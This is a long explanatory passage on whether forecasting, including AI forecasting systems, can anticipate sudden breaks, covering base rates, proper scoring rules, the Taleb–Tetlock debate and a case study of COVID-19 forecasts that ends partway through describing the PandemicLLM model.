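# Can AI-assisted forecasting anticipate sudden breaks, or does it only extend trends?

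## What counts as a discontinuity, and how is a forecast of one judged?

A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can confirm or refute. Meteorologists, economists and intelligence analysts often state forecasts as probabilities, because probabilities show their uncertainty and because anyone can later compare a large number of them with what happened. Most forecasts either extend the recent path of a series (trend extrapolation) or assume that events of a given kind will keep happening about as often as before. A discontinuity is an outcome that departs sharply from what either method would suggest, such as a pandemic, the sudden fall of a government or an abrupt jump in what a technology can do.

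Governments, hospitals and insurers have the most to gain from advance notice of sudden breaks, but forecasts of these events are the hardest to check. Sudden breaks are rare, so a forecaster who never predicts one will be right nearly all the time. Checking is more urgent now that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, produce forecasts in large numbers. A system can do well on years of ordinary questions without anyone learning how well it would forecast a break.

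### Known classes, structural breaks and unlisted possibilities

Some surprises are familiar kinds of events. Pandemics have happened many times, and another can start even if the yearly chance stays the same. The year it starts is still a discontinuity for anyone who planned on ordinary years.

A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, so that relations estimated before it no longer hold. For example, cases in an epidemic may double every week until people stay at home, and after that the old growth rate is a poor guide to next month's count. Past frequency helps less with this kind of change, and fitting the earlier data closely can make a forecast worse, since the forecaster with the most accurate estimate of the old doubling time may overshoot the most.

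Forecasters can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has described, and tournament organisers can't pose a question about it. A careful forecaster can reserve a few per cent for "something else", but that doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for.

The borders between these cases are not sharp. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) place large risks on a scale from white swans (foreseeable) to black swans (beyond anyone's imagining). They put COVID-19 nearer the white end because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic 20 years earlier.

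### Naming, pricing and dating

After a shock, people ask who "saw it coming", a phrase that covers at least three abilities. A forecaster may be able to describe a break as a possibility before it happens, give it a sound probability, or say when it will come, or at least in which period it is unusually likely.

A forecaster can name a possible break and estimate its probability well without being able to say when it will happen. Any economist can name a recession, and the share of years in which economies shrink gives a reasonable probability of one in a given year, but picking the year is harder. Conversely, someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually name and date one correctly, even though the probability they gave was wrong all along.

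Pricing usually starts from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. For something that can happen in any year the convenient form is a hazard, the chance that it happens in a given year. If the hazard is h and stays constant, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one event in n years is

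1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

At 2% a year, the chance that the event doesn't happen in ten years is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82, so the chance that it does is about 18%. Adding the yearly figures would give 20%, which is close here but badly wrong over longer periods. The same hazard implies an even chance that the event comes within about 34 years, but it doesn't indicate which year. To date the event, a forecaster needs evidence that the hazard has risen, such as reports of an unfamiliar pneumonia or troops moving to a border.

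An annual hazard of 2% is realistic. For *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled a record of large epidemics over four centuries. According to Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, they estimated a 2% chance in any year of a pandemic with an impact like COVID-19's, and about a 38% chance that someone born in 2000 would have experienced one by the time the study came out. An annual chance of exactly 2% gives about 35% over 21 years, so the unrounded annual estimate must be slightly higher.

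Base rates are less certain than this arithmetic makes them look. In a conference abstract of the same study, Marani and colleagues report that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918–1920 influenza varied from 0.27% to 1.75% between 1600 and the present. Over ten years, that is a chance of about 3% to 16%. The forecaster has to judge which period the next decade will resemble, and the data do not settle it. The difficulty is greater for events without an obvious reference class, the set of past cases counted as comparable. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recall that John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes doubted whether unique events can have probabilities at all. They add that others answer that every event is unique in some way, so the question depends on the choice of reference class.

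### The forecasters

A superforecaster is a person whose past forecasts in scored tournaments were among the most accurate. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The project trained its volunteers to avoid common biases, put the best of them in elite teams and tuned the formula that combined their answers (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting tournaments*).

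In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out, typically one dollar, if a stated event happens. Traders buy contracts they think are too cheap, and observers read the resulting price as a probability, so a price of 7 cents means a 7% chance.

An AI forecaster is a language model that outputs probabilities for future events, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure. Researchers now rank these systems on public benchmarks. The longest record of forecasting at turning points comes from an older kind of forecaster, professional economists who use models to make monthly forecasts.

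### Why the trend looks right until it breaks

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth from 1992 to 2014. They used International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts and the average of the private forecasts that Consensus Economics collects every month. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years (12%). They counted a recession as foreseen when the average forecast was for output to fall.

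| Date of the consensus forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Average error in recession years (percentage points of growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | −2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | −0.4 |

All five of the early successes date from the Great Recession or later. The April forecast missed all 70 recessions before then. The IMF's forecasts did about as badly as the private ones.

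Yet the record looks respectable if one simply counts correct calls. In April of the year before, the consensus was right about whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, or 88%. A forecaster who extended the trend by always saying "no recession" would have been right in 1,153 cases without foreseeing a single recession. Extending the trend scores even better when the event is rarer. If the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year, someone who forecasts "no pandemic" every January has an 82% chance of being right ten years in a row.

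The figure of 5 in 153 needs some care because the consensus is a forecast of growth, not a probability of recession. An economist who thought a recession 20% likely would still be right to forecast positive growth. The count is therefore a strict test of whether forecasters predicted recessions for the right year, but weak evidence of how likely they thought those recessions were. The revisions are more informative. An and colleagues find that forecasts for recession years start to fall below those for other years around the middle of the preceding year, so forecasters do take in some of the bad news. They then cut their forecasts in small steps and catch up with actual growth only as the year is ending. They are similarly late to predict booms. The pattern changes little when recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis are left out. The explanation may be missing information or incentives,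 since a false alarm can harm a forecaster's reputation more than a correct one helps it. The evidence on booms inclines An and colleagues towards missing information.

American forecasters have the same trouble with timing. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* finds that eight of their recession calls matched real recessions and only two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms, but most of the eight came after the downturn had begun.

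Judging forecasts only on the recession years would also be a mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a simulation in which an outcome varies around a mean that changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the mean and reports it. Another, the "extremist", also knows it but always adds 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. Over all cases, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the first forecaster's error rises to 1.35 and the extremist's falls to 1.16. Anyone who checks forecasts only after disasters will therefore reward people who always predict disaster. The practice has had legal consequences. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, and the scientists were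 not acquitted until 2015. So the false-alarm column in the table above matters as much as the column of recessions foreseen.

### Scoring rules

Counting right and wrong calls is a poor way to judge probabilities, especially for rare events. Penalising the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) is also flawed, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 3% chance would minimise the expected penalty by saying 0%. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews these rules. Four are common in work on forecasting, and lower scores are better in the forms given here.

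The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y:

Brier = (p − y)².

If the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q, which is why the rule is proper. On the recession data, always forecasting "no" scores 153/1,306, or 0.117. The April consensus, read as a yes or a no, scores 0.119. A forecast of 12% for every country in every year would have scored 0.103, better than either.

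That last forecaster would have been calibrated, meaning that events given a 12% chance happened about 12% of the time, but would not have helped anyone who wanted to know which country or year to worry about. Statisticians therefore split an average score into parts that measure miscalibration, the forecaster's success in telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones (discrimination), and the inherent uncertainty of the question. A forecaster can achieve calibration with a good base rate, but needs discrimination to predict when a break will happen.

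The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The log score is much harsher on near-certainty than the Brier score. The Brier penalty is never more than 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite log penalty. The organisers of FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped the log penalty at 10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) points out that this cap made their rule improper.

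Where the outcome is a quantity, such as deaths or dollars, the forecast is a whole distribution. Write F(x) for the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome being x or less. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the term in braces equals 1 if the actual outcome y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x the integrand is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be x or less?", and the integral adds these up over every threshold. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error.

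The pinball loss, also called quantile loss, grades one percentile at a time. If q is the forecaster's percentile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th), then

Pinball loss = (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y).

The pinball loss for a 90th-percentile forecast q is 0.1 for each unit by which the outcome falls short of q and 0.9 for each unit by which it exceeds q. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by giving the number they believe has a 90% chance of not being exceeded. Suppose an epidemic is growing. One forecaster extends the growth and puts the 90th percentile for next month at 1,000 cases, while another gives less weight to continued growth and says 300. If the epidemic turns and there are 100 cases, their losses are 90 and 20. If growth continues and there are 2,000 cases, their losses are 900 and 1,530. The high estimate has a slightly larger loss in many ordinary outcomes and a much smaller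 loss in a few. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles.

Proper scoring rules all rank a perfect forecaster first in expectation, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, and the differences tend to appear when the outcome is a surprise. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and is fairly spread out, while forecast G has a mean of 80 and is narrower. F gets the better log score, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. G gets the better weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because it was closer to the actual count. G was arguably more useful to a hospital manager, since its 95th percentile was 128 beds and F's was 118, though both were far too low. *Is Capability a Liability?*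 (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that a ranking of language models reversed when the same models were scored by CRPS instead of Brier score.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an event has a true chance of 3%. One forecaster says 3% and another says 1%, a threefold difference that would matter a great deal to an insurer. The table shows what each would score.

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log score if it happens | Log score if not | Expected log score |
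|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9409 | 0.0009 | 0.0291 | 3.507 | 0.030 | 0.135 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0295 | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.148 |

If an event has a 3% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 3% has an expected Brier score 0.0004, or (0.03 − 0.01)², better than one who says 1%. On a single question, the 1% forecaster scores better by 0.0008 if the event doesn't happen, and the 3% forecaster scores better by 0.0392 if it does. The standard deviation of this gap is 0.04 × √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.0068, so the standard error of the average gap over n independent questions is 0.0068/√n. The expected gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n is about 1,100. With the log score, the expected gap is 0.0132, the standard deviation is 0.191, and the required n is about 800.

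Even with 1,100 questions, the better forecaster has only a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 2,300 questions with the Brier score or 1,650 with the log score. A forecaster who answered 50 such questions a year would need 22 years to answer 1,100.

With small samples, the ranking depends heavily on luck. The Brier score favours the forecaster closer to the frequency that actually occurred, and the midpoint between the two forecasts here is 2%. In 100 questions, the 3% forecaster therefore wins only if three or more events happen, which has a probability of 58%. The two tie 23% of the time, and the 1% forecaster wins the remaining 19%. Luck also matters when the events are not rare. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A player who knows every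 true probability has an expected total Brier score of 16.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 across repeated runs of the tournament.

Telling two forecasters apart takes far fewer questions when the probabilities are not close to 0% or 100%. If the better forecaster is exactly right, the number needed is about 15 × q(1 − q)/(gap between the forecasts)², where q is the true probability. The same threefold disagreement at 30% against 10%, with 30% true, needs only about 80 questions. The tournaments that produced the superforecasters deliberately used this middle range. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, wanted questions that would resolve soon, and its question writers chose events they thought were between 10% and 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad government in 2013 or the gap between German and Spanish bond yields. Over more than 400 questions in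 four years, the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. That is strong evidence of skill in the middle of the range, but it applies to events at 1% or 3% only by assumption. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains from their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they add that nobody had tested where that happens.

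All these counts assume that the questions are independent, and a break violates that assumption. Naked Capitalism's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* reports that, near the end of the previous year, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09. That counts as 62 failures, but the forecasters missed something much closer to one event, a financial crisis that pushed dozens of economies into recession together. Someone who had foreseen the crisis would have scored 62 successes for one insight.

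Under a standard correction, if questions come in groups of m and any two outcomes within a group have correlation r, n questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For 62 recessions in one group with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. For the 1,100 questions in the worked example, in groups of 50 with a correlation of only 0.2, it is about 100, and it would take some 12,000 such questions to match 1,100 independent ones. Bracher and colleagues say the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test for comparing two forecasters, has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on each other across places. Laboratory benchmarks have the same problem. Merrill and colleagues caution that errors on questions about the same simulated world are correlated, so the usual significance calculation would overstate their evidence.

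### Yes/no forecasts and real exposure

Another limitation of yes/no forecasts is that they can leave out the size of an event. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on extreme risks, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, describe this problem in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), though they later disagreed about its implications. They separate binary predictions, which concern events that either happen or do not, from "vanilla" exposures, a term borrowed from options trading, where the gain or harm can take many values. Whether a candidate wins an election is binary, while a war can kill two hundred people or many millions. Their example is the First World War. A few observers in the early twentieth century saw that the great powers might go to war, but virtually everyone missed that the war would kill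 some twenty million people. Those observers had named the event and perhaps given it a probability, but the probability of a war left out most of what mattered, which was its scale.

A good binary forecast can even lead to the wrong bet. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who says the market will probably go up but bets that it will fall, which infuriates his boss. The trader is consistent, because he thinks a rise is more likely but that a fall, if it came, could be very large.

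The mathematics is short. Let X be the size of the harm, K a threshold, and P(x) the probability that X exceeds x. The expected harm from events above the threshold is

G = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

The yes/no forecast gives P(K), and hence the first term. The integral comes from events much bigger than K. For quantities with thin tails, such as human height, it becomes negligible beside the first term when K is large. But many social and natural harms have fat tails, with P(x) falling roughly as x to the power −α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Then G equals K × P(K) multiplied by α/(α − 1). This multiplier is 1.5 when α = 3 and 7.7 when α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration. When α is 1 or less, the integral is infinite, and *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts α below 1 for both pandemics and wars.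 A death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite. But because that limit is so high, any estimate of the average depends almost entirely on the few largest cases, which the record barely contains.

Fat tails also turn small errors in probability into large errors in estimated harm. The two forecasters in the worked example gave 3% and 1%. If α is 3, the harm that has a 1% chance of being exceeded is 1.4 times the harm that has a 3% chance. If α is 0.5, it is nine times as large. Two forecasters whose difference takes over a thousand questions to detect by Brier score may therefore disagree ninefold about how many hospital beds to build.

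Taleb and colleagues conclude that forecasting tournaments give decision makers no useful information about extreme risks, and they ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. They were replying to Tetlock and colleagues, who had argued that tournaments never aimed to measure the tails of distributions, and that people who want society to guard against catastrophes must still judge probabilities, at least implicitly, to decide which catastrophes to guard against. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a US president who, in the autumn of 2019, raises his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% after a briefing. This is a better test than the step from 15% to 17%, because a tenfold increase in risk would justify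 a good deal of spending.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that the two programmes complement each other, since better forecasters can raise alarms with fewer false positives, while others decide how many false alarms to tolerate. In their illustration, when forecasters catch half of the real threats, superforecasters also raise the alarm in 16% of the cases without a threat, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. Those rates assume events of middling frequency. If the same rates held for an event with a 2% base rate, about 6 of every 100 superforecaster alarms would be real, against 3 of every 100 from ordinary forecasters. That is a useful improvement, but most alarms would still be false. Tetlock and colleagues say that the two sides' joint paper recognised the approaches as complementary, while Taleb and colleagues say that it claimed the opposite.

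Taleb is mathematically right that P(K) alone does not give the expected harm. But the integral he adds consists entirely of the probabilities of exceeding higher and higher thresholds, so forecasting those probabilities partly solves the problem. A forecaster who answers "more than a thousand deaths?", "more than a hundred thousand?" and "more than ten million?" has sketched the curve they form, and the CRPS grades the whole curve. This is harder to do in a prediction market, because the contract for each threshold attracts few traders and its price then means little. Taleb himself objects that replacing an open-ended exposure with yes/no bets would take infinitely many of them. Above the highest threshold that anyone asks about, forecasters have to assume a shape for the tail. Waghmare and Ziegel report a proof that no proper score can confirm that shape, because for any distribution there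 is another with a quite different tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the first.

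## Who foresaw COVID-19, and at what stage?

COVID-19 is a good case for distinguishing naming a risk, estimating its probability and predicting its timing, because planners, forecasters and investors left dated records at each stage. Those records are more reliable than memory. Anyone who worried in February 2020 now looks far-sighted, and few people recall who worried just as much about earlier outbreaks that faded.

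### Planning for influenza

A decade before COVID-19, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010), a list of the emergencies the government plans for, ranked pandemic disease highest. Its examples were all influenza: the three flu pandemics of the twentieth century and the swine flu of 2009.

By 2015, chapter 2 of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* had separate entries for pandemic influenza and new diseases. Officials allowed for a flu pandemic that infected half the population and caused between 20,000 and 750,000 extra deaths, and for about 2,000 cases and 100 deaths from a new or emerging infection. Their recent example was SARS, a coronavirus disease that emerged in Asia in 2002, and they thought a new disease was unlikely to spread to the UK.

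COVID-19 was a new disease that killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, which is well within the range in the influenza entry and over two thousand times the figure for a new infection. Officials had therefore anticipated a disaster of about the right size but from the wrong kind of virus. The mistake mattered because a flu plan can rely on existing antiviral drugs and on factories that already make a new flu vaccine every year. Heather Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in July 2024 that the government had prepared for the "wrong pandemic" and that better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

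Other planners did pick the right family of viruses. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran Event 201, a tabletop exercise in which a new coronavirus spread around the world. The organisers chose a plausible scenario but gave it neither a probability nor a date, so the exercise counts only as naming the threat.

None of these planning documents predicted when a pandemic would start. The 2015 register described another flu pandemic as highly probable but its timing as impossible to forecast. Marani and colleagues' estimate of a 2% annual chance would have helped officials assess the risk of a pandemic from any type of virus, but it appeared only in 2021. Officials have since widened the entry, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a future pandemic from an as-yet unknown pathogen among the most significant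 risks. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett treats only the timing of another pandemic as uncertain.

### The alerts of late December 2019

Automated systems noticed the outbreak in Wuhan early. HealthMap, a Boston Children's Hospital system that scans online news and social media for signs of disease, sent an alert about unidentified pneumonia cases at 11:12 p.m. on 30 December. The Next Web, following a timeline by Associated Press reporters, describes it as the first warning from outside China. ProMED, an email service where specialists post and moderate outbreak reports, carried a post about the cases on the same date, according to a journal article in the PubAnnotation collection. BlueDot, a Canadian company, alerted its clients on 31 December.

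BlueDot took a feed of world news from GDELT, filtered it with machine learning and had medical experts review what was left, according to the GDELT Project's *BlueDot's Alerting System Sent One Of The Earliest Coronavirus Alerts*. HealthMap's software graded the seriousness of each alert from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 marking serious diseases. It gave its Wuhan alert a 3, according to the Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021).

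A grade of 3 was a fair summary of the published information. The first reports described a cluster of pneumonia patients, and according to the local announcement there was no apparent transmission between people and no health workers had caught the disease. Neither source showed how easily the virus spread, which decided whether the cluster would become a pandemic, so faster text processing could not have supplied it. Previous outbreaks gave little reason for a higher grade either. The 2015 British register listed more than 30 new or newly recognised infections over 25 years, and a system that flagged each as a coming pandemic would have been wrong nearly every time.

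BlueDot advertises a lead of six days over the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and nine days over the World Health Organization (WHO), measured to the agencies' public announcements. The WHO's office in China learned of the cluster on 31 December, the day of BlueDot's alert, so the company's lead over what officials knew was much smaller. In January 2020, BlueDot also published a paper forecasting where the virus would go next and, by its own account, identified eight of the top ten cities that would import it. The paper assumed that the outbreak would continue to spread and forecast only its destinations.

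### Prices from January to March 2020

Metaculus, a website that combines probability forecasts from volunteers, opened a question on 19 January about how many people the virus would infect before 2021. Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) used a scale that stopped at 100,000. When the question closed on 10 February, the WHO had counted about 40,000 cases, and the combined forecast was a 79% chance that the total would exceed 100,000.

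The same volunteers expected far too few deaths. Around 5 February their median forecast for deaths before 2021 was slightly over 10,000, up from about 3,500 shortly before. They raised it through the year, and the median was 2.04 million when Metaculus' *How many people will die* (2020) closed on 1 November. Metaculus settled the question in 2022 at 5.08 million. Part of that last gap comes from how deaths were counted, since countries had officially reported fewer than two million by the end of 2020 and the forecasters may have had the official count in mind.

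The most widely cited forecast of the period came from a group of superforecasters. The Winton Centre's *New blog* reports that on 20 February they gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later, and that they had not revised it two weeks afterwards. The question also ran on a public site, Good Judgment Open, as *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). It opened on 28 January, when the WHO had reported 2,798 cases, and asked for the total as of 20 March. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March, so the outcome given a 3% chance did happen.

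A single miss at 3% proves little, so it is more useful to ask what the forecasters could have inferred on each date. On 20 February the world total seemed to be levelling off, with about 75,000 cases in China and 1,000 elsewhere. A nearly flat total could still include a small, fast-growing part. If the Chinese total had stayed flat and cases elsewhere had doubled every four days, the world total would have risen by just over 1% in the first four days, but after 28 days it would have reached 203,000, with 128,000 of those cases outside China. A low probability was defensible on 20 February because the evidence for fast growth was still weak, with more than half of the cases outside China on one quarantined cruise ship.

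It was much less defensible two weeks later. By 5 March the WHO's count of cases outside China had risen from about 1,000 to nearly 15,000, doubling about every four days. Extending that growth for another two weeks would have given a forecast of well over 200,000 cases. Simple trend extrapolation would therefore have beaten the superforecasters if applied to cases outside China rather than to the world total.

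The superforecasters revised their forecast late and by too little. In Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), dated 13 March, they gave an 86% chance of 100,000 to 200,000 cases by 20 March, down from 96% in early March, and a 13% chance of more. The WHO had reported 125,288 cases on 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before. From the daily increase, Eurasia Group's analysts projected about 190,000 by 20 March, and warned that faster growth could easily take the total past 200,000. The latest increase was 5.9% of the previous total, and daily growth at that rate would have given about 198,000. The daily increase had also just risen from 5,000 to 7,000. On those figures, the chance of passing 200,000 was close to even.

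Stock investors reacted earlier than the superforecasters, but still late. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, closed at a record high on 19 February, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Bye Bye Bull Market* (2020). Wuhan had by then been in lockdown for almost four weeks. The VIX, a measure of expected volatility derived from option prices, began to climb on about the same day, as *The Stock Market's Wild Ride* shows. On 21 February, with large numbers of cases in Japan and South Korea, a Goldman Sachs strategist warned that a market correction looked more likely, and by the following Monday cases were surging in Italy (Fortune, 2021). In the week to 28 February, the S&P 500 fell 11% and American shares lost almost $3 trillion (Fortune, 2020).

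The 11% fall in share prices shows that investors changed their minds during the last week of February, while the superforecasters' estimate was still 3% on about 5 March. The fall can't be converted into a probability of a pandemic, because share prices reflect both the chance of an event and the size of the loss. A drop of that size could mean a small chance of a catastrophe or a large chance of a modest recession.

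The superforecasters were also slow to foresee the economic consequences. Eurasia Group reported that on 6 March they gave the euro area a 51% chance of avoiding a quarter of negative growth between July 2019 and the end of 2020, down from 78% in early February. The euro-area economy shrank in each of the first two quarters of 2020. According to Good Judgment, the company that runs the superforecaster panels, their estimate of the chance of a US recession doubled from 18% in January to 36% in March. An and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts before earlier recessions had also moved in the right direction but too slowly.

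The people who wrote the questions also underestimated the outbreak. Metaculus replaced its first infections question with *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), whose scale ran to a billion. Good Judgment Open added *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) when the WHO had reported about 2,000 deaths. All four outcomes fell in the highest range offered.

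| Question | Opened | Highest range offered | When the outcome reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections before 2021 (Metaculus) | 19 January | Over 100,000 | Settled 6 March 2020 |
| Infections before 2021, replacement (Metaculus) | 27 January | Over 1 billion | Settled January 2022 |
| Reported cases by 20 March (Good Judgment Open) | 28 January | Over 200,000 | 19 March 2020 |
| Reported deaths by 1 June (Good Judgment Open) | 21 February | Over 5,500 | 15 March 2020 |

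The question writers had limited what forecasters could express, so a forecaster who expected 20,000 deaths and one who expected two million would have given the same answer to the last question.

Epidemiologists did somewhat better at estimating the risk. In mid-February a Harvard epidemiologist told the Wall Street Journal that a global pandemic was likely and could infect 40% to 70% of the world's people (quoted in Daily Kos, *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19*). The most systematic record is McAndrew and Reich's *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). They surveyed specialists in disease modelling 13 times between 18 February and 11 May 2020, with 15 to 22 taking part each time, and averaged the answers with equal weights into one distribution.

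In the first four surveys, the experts' median forecast of US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. Over the next nine, the average error was 2.5%. The 90% intervals contained the true count all 13 times because the experts had allowed for large errors. On 16 March, when about a hundred Americans had died, they gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year. The count reached 336,802. Their intervals were so wide that they were of limited use for planning. On the same date, the lower bound for deaths by the end of the year was 6,000. But an official who read that survey would have known that the experts considered more than 250,000 deaths about as likely as not.

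The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (April 2020) that people had failed mainly by not acting on the probabilities they had. He took the superforecasters' 3% forecast and the stock market's February highs as evidence that the pandemic was hard to predict, but said that even a 10% or 20% chance would have justified quarantines and social distancing. He praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare in February 2020. She had raised a similar alarm about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of up to a million cases, but only about 30,000 occurred. Alexander does not count that as an error because she was warning about a possibility.

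Alexander is right that even a small chance of a catastrophe justifies preparation, but he excuses the forecasters too readily. An official deciding whether to close schools this month or next needs to know whether the chance is 3% or 50%, and on 5 March the case counts outside China already supported the higher figure.

### Why case forecasts failed when the curve turned

From the spring of 2020, modellers produced enough forecasts for statisticians to score them properly. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect these forecasts in one format, as *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes. For cases, each team submitted seven percentiles, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th, for each week and place. The Hub's staff then built an ensemble forecast by taking the median of all the teams' values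 at each percentile.

They also built a simple baseline that assumed no trend. Its central forecast for each of the next four weeks was the latest week's case count, with a range based on past changes in the count. A team that could not beat this baseline had added nothing by modelling the epidemic.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored 9.7 million case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021 using the weighted interval score, an approximation to the CRPS. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the nation as a whole. The ensemble beat it at both levels. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* scored the models by percentage error and similarly found that about two-thirds did worse than a forecast of no change, and about a third did worse than a straight-line forecast.

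The errors were largest when cases changed fastest. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasters' 95% intervals. In the last ensemble forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, the true count fell outside the interval in most places at every horizon. The CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts. The teams generally forecast too few cases as waves rose and too many as waves fell, and they forecast an increase most often at the peak.

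Compounding explains much of the error in case forecasts. If cases multiply by g each week, the count after four weeks is the present count times g⁴. A team that estimates g at 1.3 from recent data will forecast 2.9 times the present count. If people become cautious and g falls to 1.1, the true multiple is 1.5, so the forecast is nearly double the true count. If a new variant raises g from 1.0 to 1.5, a forecast of no change is about a fifth of the true count. Reported cases also lag behind infections, so a modeller's latest estimate of the growth rate is already out of date.

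The models mostly left out the factors that change the growth rate, g. Only three of the 26 that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Many were also overconfident. The baseline model predicted a flat line through every surge, but it outscored most teams in the rising and falling phases because its prediction range was wider.

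Death forecasts fared better than case forecasts because deaths follow cases by several weeks, so a turn in cases gave modellers advance notice of a turn in deaths. No comparable signal preceded turns in cases. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that the ensemble's death forecasts beat the baseline in all but three weeks of the study.

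### A language model that reads variant reports

News about a variant is one possible early signal, but it usually comes as text, which conventional epidemic models cannot use. Du, Zhao and colleagues built PandemicLLM to use such text (*Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, 2025). The details here come from their 2024 preprint, *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*.

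The researchers further trained LLaMA 2, an openly available language model from Meta, on descriptions of about 300 words for each US state and week. The descriptions covered the state's population and health system, its current restrictions, trends in cases, hospital admissions and vaccinations, and the properties and spread of virus variants. A small neural network also fed the admissions series into the model as numbers. The model then assigned probabilities to five outcomes for admissions one and three weeks ahead, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

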